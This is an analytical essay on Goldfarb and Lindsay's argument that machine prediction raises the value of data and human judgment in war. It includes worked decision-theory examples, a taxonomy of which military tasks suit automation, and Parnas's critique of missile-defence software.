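# Prediction and Judgment in War: Whether AI Makes Data and Human Judgment More Valuable

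## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology, argue that artificial intelligence (AI) will make people more important in war. Machine learning, the technique behind current AI, has made prediction much easier. They argue that this makes good data and human judgment more valuable, because predictions must be based on data and people must judge what to do with them.

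Goldfarb and Lindsay oppose the view that AI will replace soldiers and commanders, and so make war faster and more decisive. General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that the future of warfare had already arrived. According to NHPR's *Why the U.S. isn't ready for wars of the future* (2024), they hold that technology has changed warfare more in the past several years than in the decades since the airplane, the radio and mechanization reached the battlefield. When the United States attacked Iran with the help of AI in early 2026, Angelo (2026), in *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, wrote of bombs that can drop "faster than the speed of thought". Many people who fear military AI also assume that machines will replace humans. They worry that machines able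 to sense and respond faster than humans would tempt states to strike first. Goldfarb and Lindsay describe that worry in The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, but reject the assumption that machines can and will replace human warriors.

The claims that AI will replace people in war, make war faster and make it more decisive are separate, and Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) do not reject them equally. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, they allow that AI may make war faster and more volatile, but they doubt that it will end wars quickly. An enemy who cannot beat the machines at the problem they solve well has strong reason to change the problem by corrupting data, spreading disinformation or undermining an alliance's cohesion, and such wars can drag on.

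### The authors and the order of their works

Goldfarb is a professor of marketing at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. According to the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research body, he studies the economics of AI and other digital technology, mostly as they affect marketing, health care and online platforms. According to his curriculum vitae (2026), Lindsay earned a master's degree in computer science at Stanford and served as an intelligence officer in the US Navy from 1996 to 2003 and later in the reserve. He then earned a doctorate in political science at MIT and now teaches at Georgia Tech. His book *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020) is about how the systems that armed forces buy to reduce uncertainty create new uncertainty.

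The argument began in economics with *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2016 draft in which Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016) asked which kinds of human labour AI would replace and which it would make more useful. Their answer depended on separating prediction from judgment, and they brought it to a wide readership in the book *Prediction Machines* (2018). Goldfarb and Lindsay applied it to war in the 2020 paper, which the Brookings Institution published that November. The fullest statement is *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in the journal *International Security* in which Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) add that good data and clear judgment may be absent in war, or less available than in business. They therefore expect uncertainty, friction inside military organizations and chronic controversy.

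Lindsay has since developed the argument further on his own. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) attributes the success of commercial AI to the institutions around it, such as shared data standards and enforceable agreements, which war tends to break. In *The More Dismal Science* (2024), he criticizes as plausible but incomplete what he calls the "input theory" of military AI, the assumption that whoever has the best data, computing power and algorithms will have the most military power. He applied the argument to the Iran campaign in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (March 2026), where he stressed that decades of investment and skilled staff lay behind the software. In a foreword written with AI assistance, the US Army's own press similarly warns readers of Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026) not to expect an advantage from replacing military judgment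 with faster computation.

### The four parts of a decision

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide every decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Suppose a drone crew is watching a road near the front, and a covered truck is heading along it towards a town. The data are the live video and everything already on file, including images of trucks labelled by analysts, records of past traffic on the road and intercepted radio calls. The prediction is an estimate of what the truck is. Software compares the video with the stored images and puts the chance that it is a rocket launcher at 80 percent and a farmer's truck at 20 percent. The judgment is how much it matters to destroy a launcher, how bad it would be to kill a farmer, and how bad it would be to let a launcher through. The action is to fire a missile, or to hold fire and keep following the truck. The crew then gets new video of the road,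 and the cycle starts again.

Soldiers know this cycle as the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act. Goldfarb and Lindsay match observing with data, orienting with prediction, deciding with judgment and acting with action. They call the cycle a useful heuristic, but in a real headquarters the four parts run in parallel and feed back into one another.

The match is loosest at the third part, which the 2020 paper calls "judgment" and Lindsay in 2023 calls "decision". A decision combines the estimate with the values, and once both are fixed, a computer can calculate the choice. Judgment is the setting of the values, which Goldfarb and Lindsay reserve for people.

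### Prediction and judgment in the strict sense

Goldfarb and Lindsay take their definition of prediction from *Prediction Machines*, which calls it "the process of filling in missing information" from the data at hand. A prediction need not concern the future. Identifying a truck in a photograph is a prediction, and so is translating an intercepted message. Lindsay also counts the work of systems that generate text, images and software code as prediction. The definition covers much of what officers ordinarily call judgment, such as a seasoned intelligence officer's sense of what lies behind a ridge or what the enemy will do at dawn. Machines may well come to do these tasks better than officers do.

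Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) give the strictest definition of judgment in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. In standard decision theory, a person must choose an action without knowing the true state of the world. Each pairing of an action with a state has a known payoff, and the person picks the action with the highest average payoff, weighting each state by its probability. Better prediction improves these probabilities. Agrawal and his co-authors instead assume that somebody has to work out the payoffs, which takes time and effort, and they call this work judgment.

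Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment. If the bank knows whether the payment is fraudulent, the choice is easy. If it is uncertain, it also has to know how much it would lose by refusing an honest customer and how much by approving a fraudulent payment.

The drone crew is in the same position. A commander might score the four possible results as follows, in arbitrary units.

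| | The truck is a launcher (80%) | The truck is a farmer's (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | +10 | −50 |
| Hold fire | −10 | 0 |

Striking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 on average, and holding fire is worth 0.8 × (−10) = −8, so striking is the less bad choice. A different commander, or the same one fighting among a population whose support the campaign depends on, might score the farmer's death at −100. Striking then falls to −12, and the crew should hold fire. The software's estimate is 80 percent in both cases, but the change in judgment raises the level of confidence at which a strike becomes worthwhile from about 71 percent to about 83 percent.

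A commander can also set that threshold before the drone takes off, and a machine can then apply it to a thousand trucks. A person still makes the judgment, but makes it earlier. Goldfarb and Lindsay decide whether machines can take over a military task by asking how good the data are and how far people can settle their values in advance.

Judgment also has a looser sense in this literature. Lindsay uses the word to cover "all manner of meaning, value, preference, or care", and a year later treats what is worth killing and dying for as its highest question. The looser sense makes it easier to believe that machines have no judgment, but harder to test that belief. An experimenter could at least look for judgment in the strict sense.

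### Complements and substitutes

Two goods are complements if a fall in the price of one raises the value of the other. When bread gets cheaper, people eat more of it and want more butter. Goods are substitutes if a fall in the price of one lowers the value of the other, because people can use the cheaper one instead. Agrawal and colleagues describe the spreadsheet as both a substitute and a complement. It replaced bookkeepers' work of recalculating accounts whenever a figure changed, and made accountants and analysts far more productive.

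In the drone crew example, recognition software substitutes for the analyst who used to watch the footage. It complements the camera feed, which it needs for images to classify, and the officer who weighs the value of destroying a launcher against the harm of killing a farmer. The software makes recognition easy enough that the force can check every truck on every road, and someone must then decide, in advance or on the spot, what to do about each one.

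The step from this to the importance of humans in war depends on two premises. The first is that prediction and judgment are complements, which the economists do not claim is always true. In their formal model it holds as long as judgment is not too difficult, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb write elsewhere that "not all human judgment will be a complement to AI". The second premise is that only people can supply the judgment. The 2019 chapter states this as an assumption, on the ground that beyond simple experiments in closed settings nobody had a way for an AI to work out values that reside with humans. That was reasonable in 2019, but it depends on the technology of the time, and the economics does not guarantee it.

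### Three waves of military automation

Goldfarb and Lindsay support their economic argument with history. They say that machines took over one part of the cycle after another, and that human work moved to a different part each time.

Militaries automated action first. Industrial-age armies could move faster and fire from further away, but they could not aim well, so they made up for it with massed fire, from musket volleys to area bombing, which took very large forces. Then satellites, sensors and digital networks automated the collection of data. Guided weapons allowed smaller forces to hit what they aimed at, if somebody had found the target, understood what it was and coordinated the strike. Headquarters grew, their staffs became more educated, and people spent their days connecting systems, negotiating access to data and hunting for glitches. The sensors also produced more information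 than anyone could read. Machine learning now processes that surplus by automating prediction. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, picks out possible targets from satellite images and other intelligence.

Some automated weapons do not fit this sequence. Lindsay himself points out that nineteenth-century naval mines exploded on contact and that air defence systems such as the American Patriot have long had fully automatic modes. In that mode, a Patriot battery completes the whole cycle without human involvement, acting on values that officers and engineers chose beforehand. In such cases human judgment moved to an earlier time, when people wrote the rules, rather than to a neighbouring part of the cycle.

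A more serious problem with using this pattern to predict the future is that people have less work left to move to. After the first two waves, they could move to work that machines could not yet do. After the third, judgment is the only part that machines have not begun to take. Lindsay raised this problem in a 2022 interview with Georgia Tech's news service. "So, when are we going to automate judgment," he asked, or are there parts of it that no one can automate?

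### Three questions to hold

Evidence can partly test whether the argument is true of war. The argument implies that forces with poor data or unclear aims should get little from good software, and that people should add something when they work with a machine's predictions. The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, and a growing number of experiments, provide evidence on both points. The number of targets struck in a day, which dominated early coverage of the Iran campaign, measures tempo and doesn't help test either point.

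Dependence on data and judgment may not slow competition between states, because friction inside armed forces could delay the benefits of military AI without making any government less eager to buy it. Lindsay notes that high hopes for the technology in the Chinese and American defence communities already push both to invest, and adds that if chips, data and talent are sources of power, states will fight over those too.

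The argument may not hold for AI that can handle many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, without being built for each. Goldfarb and Lindsay set this possibility aside in 2020, attributing the excitement of the time to machine learning rather than to progress toward automating the human mind, and in 2023 Lindsay called artificial general intelligence "still just science fiction". But he also reports that American planners in the Iran campaign used Claude, a general-purpose language model, to sort information and to help decide on targets and priorities. He classes Claude as a decision-support system, software that informs people and leaves the decision to them. But ranking targets means weighing what each is worth, which is judgment in the strict sense, and a planner who accepts a suggested ranking has let the software do some of the judging.

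## Why cheaper prediction can raise or lower the value of judgment

Cheaper prediction makes judgment more valuable under some conditions and less valuable under others. Agrawal and colleagues set out these conditions in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2017 draft marked "very preliminary", and revised them for the 2019 chapter *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. Their model is simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows which parts of the argument about war follow from the economics and which rest on assumptions about machines.

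### The model

In the model, a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action is always worth S. The risky action is worth either a high amount, R, or a low amount, r, with S between them. The world is in one of two states, with probabilities μ and 1 − μ. The drone crew faced a similar choice when the truck could have been a rocket launcher or a farmer's truck, but its commander had already assigned a value to every outcome. In the model, nobody has done that yet, and the person has only a rough expectation for each state. The chance that the risky action would be worth R is v1 in the first state and v2 in the second.

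Better sensors do not resolve uncertainty about values. A commander may be certain which militia occupies a building and still not know whether attacking that militia would help or harm the campaign.

Prediction reveals which state is true, and Agrawal and his co-authors first assume that it is always right. Judgment reveals whether the risky action is worth R or r in a given state. Judgment takes time. In each period the person thinks about one state and has some chance, λ, of reaching an answer, and later results count for less. Two further assumptions keep both prediction and judgment relevant. A person who has neither takes the safe action, and so does a person who has worked out that the risky action is right in one state and wrong in the other but cannot tell which state is true.

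Prediction and judgment are complements if judgment adds more to the person's average result with prediction than without it, and substitutes if it adds less. If V0 is the average result with neither, VP with prediction alone, VJ with judgment alone and VPJ with both, then judgment adds VPJ − VP with prediction and VJ − V0 without it.

### A case where prediction raises the value of judgment

The next two cases use illustrative numbers that do not come from the economists. Both set R = 10, S = 0, r = −20 and μ = 0.5, and treat judgment as free to keep the arithmetic short.

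Suppose armed men have moved into a compound and are equally likely to belong to either of two militias. A strike could weaken an enemy, worth 10, or wreck talks that were about to win that militia over, worth −20. Nobody has yet worked out which outcome to expect for either militia, so v1 = v2 = 0.5. Leaving the compound alone is worth 0.

With neither prediction nor judgment, a strike is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5 on average, so the commander leaves the compound alone and gets 0. If software identifies the militia but nobody thinks about what a strike on it is worth, a strike is still worth −5 on average, so the commander again gets 0.

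Suppose the commander has no software but works out the worth of striking each militia. There is a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance that both strikes are worth 10, in which case the commander can strike without knowing who is inside. If only one of the militias is worth striking, a blind strike is worth −5 on average, so the commander does not strike. Judgment alone is therefore worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5.

With both the software and judgment, the commander knows who is inside and what a strike on them is worth. Half the time a strike is worth 10 and the commander strikes, and otherwise the commander holds back, so the expected value is 0.5 × 10 = 5. The software raises the value of judgment from 2.5 to 5.

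### A case where prediction lowers it

An air defence crew sees a radar track that is equally likely to be an incoming missile or a foreign reconnaissance aircraft. The missile is clearly worth shooting down, so v1 = 1. Shooting down the aircraft would probably widen the war for little gain, but there is some chance it would be worth it, so v2 = 0.2.

With neither prediction nor judgment, firing is worth 10 if the track is a missile and 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−20) = −14 if it is an aircraft. The average is −2, so the crew holds fire and gets 0. With prediction alone, the crew fires at missiles and holds fire on aircraft, and gets an average of 0.5 × 10 = 5.

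With judgment alone, the crew has a 0.2 chance of concluding that the aircraft is also worth shooting down, in which case it can fire at any track and get 10. Otherwise a blind shot is worth −5, so the crew holds fire. Judgment alone therefore yields 0.2 × 10 = 2. With both prediction and judgment, the crew gets 10 from every missile, and 10 from the aircraft in the one case in five where that shot is worth taking, for an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 6. Judgment adds 2 without prediction and 1 with it.

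| | Militia compound | Radar track |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction alone | 0 | 5 |
| Judgment alone | 2.5 | 2 |
| Both | 5 | 6 |
| What judgment adds without prediction | 2.5 | 2 |
| What judgment adds with prediction | 5 | 1 |

A crew without prediction software cannot tell missiles from aircraft. Working out whether to fire at an aircraft is useful to that crew because the answer might free it to fire at everything, missiles included. With software that identifies missiles, the crew can fire at them without working this out, so judgment is useful only when an aircraft appears.

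### The general result

Agrawal and colleagues prove that prediction and judgment are complements when the difference between v1 and v2 is small and substitutes when it is large. In other words, prediction replaces judgment when knowing the facts is enough to know what to do. If the two chances are equal, as with the militias, prediction and judgment are always complements.

The difference may have to be very large. If the crew is only 90 percent sure that the missile is worth intercepting, perhaps because interceptors are running low, prediction alone yields 3.5, judgment alone 1.8 and both together 5.5. Judgment adds 1.8 without prediction and 2 with it, so the two are complements again, though barely. With the other numbers unchanged, they are complements below about 92 percent. Different payoffs would move that threshold, but in this example a little doubt about the values is enough to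 restore the economists' usual conclusion.

The 2019 chapter assumes the same v in both states, so the radar case cannot arise. It addresses a slightly different question, which is when a small improvement in judgment is worth more to someone who has prediction. This depends on how fast the person thinks. Without prediction, a fast thinker considers one state and, if the risky action looks right there, goes on to consider the other, so better judgment helps in both rounds. With prediction, the fast thinker considers only the true state and the improvement helps once, which makes prediction and judgment substitutes. A slower thinker would consider only one state in any case and gains more from better judgment when prediction ensures that it is the right state, so for that person they are complements.

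Take an example with payoffs of 10, 6 and 1 and even chances throughout. If the delay from thinking loses more than 25 percent of a decision's value, thinking isn't worthwhile even when the state is certain. Between 25 and about 3 percent, prediction and judgment are complements. Below about 3 percent they are substitutes, because judgment is so easy that prediction saves people some of it. Agrawal and colleagues say in their summary that judgment must not be too difficult for the two to be complements, but they omit that it must not be too easy either.

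In practice, predictions are neither perfect nor always available, and a designer often has to trade accuracy against availability. A recognition system can report every possible launcher and often be wrong, or report only the clear ones and give no prediction for the rest. The 2017 draft includes a proof that better judgment shifts the best design towards accuracy, because people who judge well cope better when no prediction arrives. According to the draft, the trade-off can also be read as a choice between predictions that people can understand and reliable ones.

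They also found that tasks where judgment is moderately difficult generally gain most from prediction, though they warn that the relationship is not straightforward, because it depends on all the payoffs at once. When judgment is very hard, people cannot do much with the better information, and when it is easy, they manage well without it.

### Judgment fixed in advance

In the basic model, people forget the payoffs after each decision and must work them out again for the next one. This assumption suits a commander facing a unique situation, but not a task like the drone crew's, where one threshold set before take-off can serve for a thousand trucks. In a later part of the draft, Agrawal and his co-authors let people remember the payoffs, so one act of judgment covers every later case of the same kind.

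The radar crew could decide in advance to fire at missiles and spare aircraft. This rule yields a payoff of 5 per track without anyone's attention. Judging each aircraft individually would add 1, so the crew does better with the rule if the time spent thinking reduces the payoff by more than that. This is usually the case when a crew has only seconds to act, because its judgment adds little unless it has done the thinking beforehand.

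In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, Steven Fino, a US Air Force officer, drew the same lesson for the armed forces from the economists' book. The book calls people who understand both an organization's aims and its machines "reward function engineers", and Fino expected military planners and subject experts to fill that role. He also stressed that organizations tend to adopt prediction machines where prediction is hard. The machines will still make mistakes there, and handling those mistakes can require more human judgment than before.

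Real environments have far more than two states, and the 2019 chapter by Agrawal and colleagues goes beyond the draft by modeling N states, of which a machine can identify m. When one of the other states occurs, nobody can tell which it is, so the best choice is a default action. If the machine can identify more states, judgment becomes more valuable because people can usefully think about more situations. If the world becomes more complex and the machine does not improve, both prediction and judgment lose value because the states nobody can identify occur more often.

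In the paper's model, the states the machine can identify fall into two groups. In the most common states, people have already learned the best action and can program it. In the others, somebody has to judge on the spot. Suppose there are ten equally likely situations with the payoffs of the militia case, and judging on the spot loses a fifth of a decision's value through delay. A situation with a programmed answer is then worth 5 on average, one that a person judges on the spot is worth 4, and one that gets the default action is worth 0. The last column of the table shows the gain from halving the delay.

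| | Programmed | Judged on the spot | Default | Average result | Gain from faster judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.1 | 0.20 |
| The machine learns to pick out one more situation | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| Instead, people write rules for two more situations | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3.3 | 0.10 |

Better prediction raises the value of judgment made on the spot, but the rise may be temporary. Agrawal and his co-authors point out that when people judge a new kind of situation, they also create an opportunity to study their decisions and program them. The better rules that result lower the value of judging on the spot.

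They also question the common belief that people will keep the most complex tasks. A machine can follow a default as easily as a person can, so the situations people know least about may be "more, not less, amenable to automation". People would keep the situations in between, which are recognizable but too rare for anybody to have written a rule. They offer this as speculation, and it transfers poorly to war because it assumes a safe action that is worth the same in every state. The drone crew had no such action, since it would lose 10 by holding fire if the truck was a launcher. Where doing nothing can be disastrous, somebody has to choose the default, and that choice may be the most consequential judgment.

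Contracts raise the same issue. Parties that can predict more can agree in advance on what each will do in more circumstances. Where they still need judgment, they cannot write the right action into the contract, so the buyer has to assess the other side's work subjectively. According to the chapter, better prediction should increase both advance agreement and subjective assessment.

### What "more valuable" means

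In these results, "more valuable" refers to the gain from having good judgment, or a little more of it, when everything else stays the same. It does not measure how many people will be employed to judge, so judgment may gain value while the people who used to supply it lose their jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, said that it was no longer worth training radiologists. Agrawal and colleagues replied that someone must still weigh the harm of a needless biopsy against that of a missed cancer, but they left open whether that should be the radiologist. Physicians later in the patient's care could do it, or hospitals could create a new job that combines radiology with pathology.

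The result also does not imply that people will make better decisions. The model assumes that a person always makes the best choice the available information allows, so extra information can never do harm. Whether real people use predictions that well has to be tested in experiments. People also need a reason to do the work of judging. Athey, Bryan and Gans modelled an organization that must decide whether a person or an AI has the final say. When the organization wants the person to make the effort of learning the payoffs, it is more likely to leave the decision to that person and to invest less in making the AI reliable. A very good prediction system can therefore weaken people's motive to supply the judgment needed to use it.

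A person need not take part in each decision either, as the radar crew's rule for missiles and aircraft shows.

The model is also limited by having only one decision-maker, as "Prediction and Judgment in War" acknowledges. In war, the enemy's actions affect which state is true. An enemy who discovers that the radar crew always spares aircraft will build weapons that look like aircraft, which will change both the chance that a track is a missile and the value of holding fire. A rule that was right when the crew wrote it can become wrong because the enemy adapts to it. This favours keeping people available to revise the rules, but that conclusion does not follow from the model's equations.

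### The assumption that only humans judge

The arithmetic is the same whoever does the judging. If a second machine worked out what a strike on each militia was worth, the value of its work would also rise from 2.5 to 5. The conclusion that people become more valuable therefore depends on the premise that only people can judge. Agrawal and colleagues state this as an assumption, adding that finding out the payoffs "is not a prediction problem".

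Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb had separated prediction and judgment less strictly in an early article, *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*. They wrote that the line between the two "isn't clear cut" and that people would recast some judgment tasks as a series of predictions, though they still expected judgment skills to gain value overall. Their book gives an example. The makers of a self-driving car do not have to specify the value of every manoeuvre if the car can predict what a human driver would do, because the driver's behaviour already reflects those values. Fino objected that asking what a human driver would do is too loose, since it would make data from ordinary motorists seem just as useful for soldiers driving tanks. His objection concerns the choice of data, however, and leaves open whether a machine with the right data could learn people's values from their choices.

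Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have returned to the question several times since language models became widespread. In *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* (2024), they applied their original account to systems that write and draw, describing them as prediction engines whose success depends on relevant data and human judgment.

In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) imagined an island of millions of tireless geniuses who can do anything that a computer can. They argued that the distribution of judgment would decide who gains from these geniuses. Among call centre workers, AI raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent for novices, while the most skilled gained little. They attributed this to skilled workers having been better at predicting the right reply, which the software could now do for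 everyone. They contrasted this with a study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, which reported that AI helped the best scientists most because they could tell which suggestions were promising. MIT, where he had been a student, said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the study's data, so the study does not support their argument. They also added a qualification missing from the earlier work, that more sophisticated AI "may redefine which forms of judgment remain scarce".

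Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) made the most substantial revision a month later in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, which splits judgment into two abilities. Opportunity judgment is noticing that something is worth doing or improving. Payoff judgment, which corresponds to judgment in the earlier model, is knowing which action to take in a given state. They prove that opportunity judgment always complements a tool that makes mental work easier, while payoff judgment may not.

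Better prediction tools can raise or lower the value of judgment because people who have them put in less effort of their own. If their effort falls only a little, the work succeeds more often, and the ability to act well on the results becomes more valuable. If it falls a great deal, the work succeeds less often, and that ability loses value. In the example of a doctor with a diagnostic tool, the ability becomes more valuable because diagnoses are more accurate even though the doctor tries less hard. Under the formula used to study wages, the effects of the better tool and the reduced effort cancel exactly, so the value of payoff judgment doesn't change.

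The evidence for this division is thin so far. Agrawal and colleagues cite an experiment in which Roldán-Monés gave an AI tool to randomly chosen students in a debating competition. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger ones gained in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the tool replaced skill in clarity and amplified judgment in the other three, but acknowledge the experiment did not measure skill and judgment separately.

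They also model full automation, which they say requires people to specify judgment beforehand. An automated system notices only a fraction of the opportunities for improvement that a person would, and the loss accumulates over rounds. Suppose a person has an 80 percent chance of finding an improvement in each round and stops after the first round without one, making four improvements on average. A system that is nine-tenths as good at noticing has a 72 percent chance in each round and makes about 2.6, so it must gain over 50 percent more from each improvement to match the person's total gain. They conclude that better tools may, paradoxically, make full automation less attractive, because the tools make flexible human judgment more productive.

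The paradox depends on a comparison in which better tools improve the person's results while the automated system stays the same, although the same advances in AI would probably improve both. The paper no longer assumes that only humans judge, but it still assumes that the system's judgment can at best equal the person's. Even this weaker assumption is in tension with the introduction, which describes generative AI as providing "aspects of both types of judgment". The model leaves both types with the person who uses the tool.

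*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, October 2025), by the same economists, examines AI that produces new knowledge. It distinguishes routine workers, who apply existing knowledge, from geniuses, who can answer new questions at a cost that rises with the distance from existing knowledge. When AI geniuses arrive, human geniuses at first specialize in the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. In the long run, AI may completely displace routine workers if it becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses. Human geniuses keep their role in this model because they can answer the hardest questions at a lower cost than AI, but that advantage shrinks as AI becomes more efficient.

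## Which military tasks the argument says can be automated

In their 2020 paper, Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks into four groups by whether they meet each of two conditions for automation, good data and values settled in advance.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Defined judgment | Automation advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation risk (targeting error) |
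| Difficult judgment | Human-machine teaming (intelligence and planning) | Human advantage (strategy and command) |

Judgment is "defined" when people can say in advance which action should follow from each prediction. In the paper's medical example, some diagnoses lead straight to one treatment, so software that makes the diagnosis could also choose the treatment. But patients who share a diagnosis of diabetes or depression may need different treatments, so a doctor has to judge each case.

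Logistics and administration meet both conditions because peacetime bureaucracy has sorted the work into forms, categories and rules. An army has years of records on how fast truck engines wear out, and everyone agrees that the trucks should be kept running. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect software to take over many such tasks completely. But the value of efficient logistics depends on the plan it supports. As they wrote in The National Interest, just-in-time resupply could not have made up for Russia's failure to plan for determined Ukrainian resistance in 2022.

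Intelligence and planning staffs have plenty of data, but the labels needed to interpret the data are often missing or misleading, and a change of mission can make an archive irrelevant. Software can sort the material, but people have to guide the software and check its results, which Goldfarb and Lindsay say takes a lot of effort.

Strategy and command meet neither condition, because wars have few close precedents and the people running them often disagree about their aims. Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a commander's work into defining the mission, managing operations and motivating people. They think AI might help with management, which mixes prediction with judgment, but is little help in deciding what a force should achieve and what it must not do.

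Automation is riskiest when the goal is clear and the data are poor. A weapon assigned to destroy tanks, but trained on few images of tanks in the local terrain, may fire at tractors or at its own side. The clear goal makes the task tempting to automate, and people may not notice the gap in the data until the weapon fires. Targeting tasks could involve any combination of clear or unclear goals and good or poor data. Shooting down a rocket headed for a base needs little fresh judgment, while bombing a house where a militia leader may be staying with his family needs a great deal.

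The column headings refer to the quantity of data, though quality is also a requirement in the 2020 text. In the summary of their 2022 article, Goldfarb and Lindsay instead use the phrase "quality data and clear judgment." The distinction matters in war because even ten years of recordings of an enemy's peacetime exercises may reveal little about how that enemy will fight.

### How a task changes cells

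An enemy can move a task from the left column to the right by using tactics that are new to the software or by corrupting its data. It can also move a task from the top row to the bottom. If it parks rocket launchers beside a hospital, the software recognizes them as well as before, but a standing order to destroy launchers is no longer enough to decide what to do. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to do both and to challenge the rules and norms under which automated weapons operate.

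Lindsay describes another reason for enemies to avoid the fights that machines are good at. War tests how much each side will suffer for its aims, and sending an army of robots to fight doesn't show this. An enemy may try to find out by attacking civilians, spreading the war to places without robots, or prolonging it.

A change of mission can make a task harder to automate by making existing data less useful and judgments more difficult. When an army that has defeated another army starts to police the same territory, its archive of tank images loses most of its use, and its officers have to argue about who counts as an enemy. Tasks can also become easier to automate once people have judged a new kind of case often enough to write a rule for it.

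### Air defence in peace, war and crisis

Air defence shows how much one task's suitability for automation can vary. Goldfarb and Lindsay do not work through this example, but applying their two conditions to it gives the following results.

| Setting | Data | Judgment | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | Plentiful, since most aircraft fly scheduled routes and broadcast their identity | Defined: track and report, but do not fire | Automation advantage |
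| First days of a conventional war | Sparse, since the enemy uses new tactics and jams sensors | Defined: shoot down attackers | Automation risk |
| Months into the same war | Plentiful, after many similar attacks | Defined: shoot down attackers | Automation advantage, until the enemy changes weapons |
| Crisis with civilian traffic | Sparse on how an attack would begin | Difficult, since a mistake could kill passengers or start a war | Human advantage |

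Automated systems can make fatal errors early in a war. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, cites a case from 2003 in which a Patriot battery's automated system mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy. The operators were able to intervene but did not correct the error, and an American F-18 pilot died. Having people present was not a sufficient safeguard.

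The crisis also shows that the two conditions are linked. Suppose a commander values shooting down an attacker at 10, letting one through at −90, and hitting a friendly aircraft at −100. Firing is then the better choice when the chance that a track is hostile exceeds 50 percent. In the crisis, the aircraft hit by mistake may be an airliner. If the commander values that outcome at −1,900, the threshold rises to 95 percent. Data that make the software 80 percent sure a track is hostile are therefore good enough for the war but not for the crisis.

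The table also leaves out how much time people have to decide. By both conditions, people should decide during the crisis whether to fire, but a missile may leave them only minutes, so the default they chose beforehand may determine whether they fire.

### Why business suits automation better than war

In a 2023 article, Lindsay argues that some tasks have good data and clear judgment because of institutions, which he defines as the human-built "rules of the game" that let people act together. Data depend on shared standards, quality control and agreements about who may use what. Judgment depends on procedures for hearing opinions, settling disputes and teaching common values.

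A ride-hailing company can automate routes and billing because standard digital maps exist, it has records of many earlier trips, and the company, its drivers and its passengers agree on what a successful trip is. The human driver still handles passenger safety and crowded streets.

War undermines each of these supports. Enemies share no standards and have strong reasons to lie. Wars are rare, so armed forces get few chances to learn from them. Enemies disagree about goals, and usually so do the services, parties and allies on each side. Lindsay adds that the outbreak of a war is itself evidence of unpredictability, because if both sides had understood the balance of power and interests, they would have preferred a deal to the losses of fighting.

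Because institutions supply both data and agreement, a war that damages them can leave a task with worse data and less agreement, moving it down and to the right in the four-way table. Automation still succeeds in parts of some wars because geography, shared infrastructure and customary restraint constrain even enemies, and each armed force is an institution with its own doctrine and routines. Lindsay therefore expects automation to work best in military activities that resemble civilian ones, such as personnel, medicine and supply. He also expects it to work well for authoritarian governments that watch their own populations, since they have plenty of data and agree on the goal of staying in power.

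Lindsay checks war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell proposed in 2017 for tasks that suit machine learning. War mostly fails to meet them, because its inputs and outputs are poorly defined, its goals are contested, and the patterns a machine must learn keep changing. If AI speeds up war, as its advocates expect, those patterns will change faster, which will weaken the stability that machine learning relies on. War more easily meets the condition that a task tolerate errors, because commanders accept that some bombs miss, though not in nuclear operations or hostage rescues.

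Two of the conditions are outdated, namely that a suitable task should need no long chains of reasoning and no detailed explanation of the result. Language models now reason at length and explain their answers, although an explanation may not match how the model reached the answer.

The claim that war offers few repetitions is also only partly true, because a long war repeats the same small decisions thousands of times. The fighting in Ukraine has given both armies a huge number of similar drone strikes and artillery missions to learn from. Lindsay's argument is therefore stronger for the opening of a war and for its overall direction than for routine engagements in its third year.

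### Parnas and the missile shield

Lindsay finds an early version of his argument in a dispute about missile defence. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear missiles obsolete, and the Strategic Defense Initiative set out to design an automated system that could shoot them down. David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on programs for military aircraft for more than eight years, advised the project on computing until he resigned in June 1985. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he argued that nobody could ever be justified in trusting the system.

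The software would have to recognize missiles and decoys whose characteristics nobody could know before the battle. It would have to meet strict deadlines on a network that the attack might partly destroy, while its many components kept changing independently. No test could reproduce a real nuclear attack. Military software normally becomes reliable because people repair it in use, and Parnas recalled programmers flying to Navy ships by helicopter to make such repairs. A nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for them.

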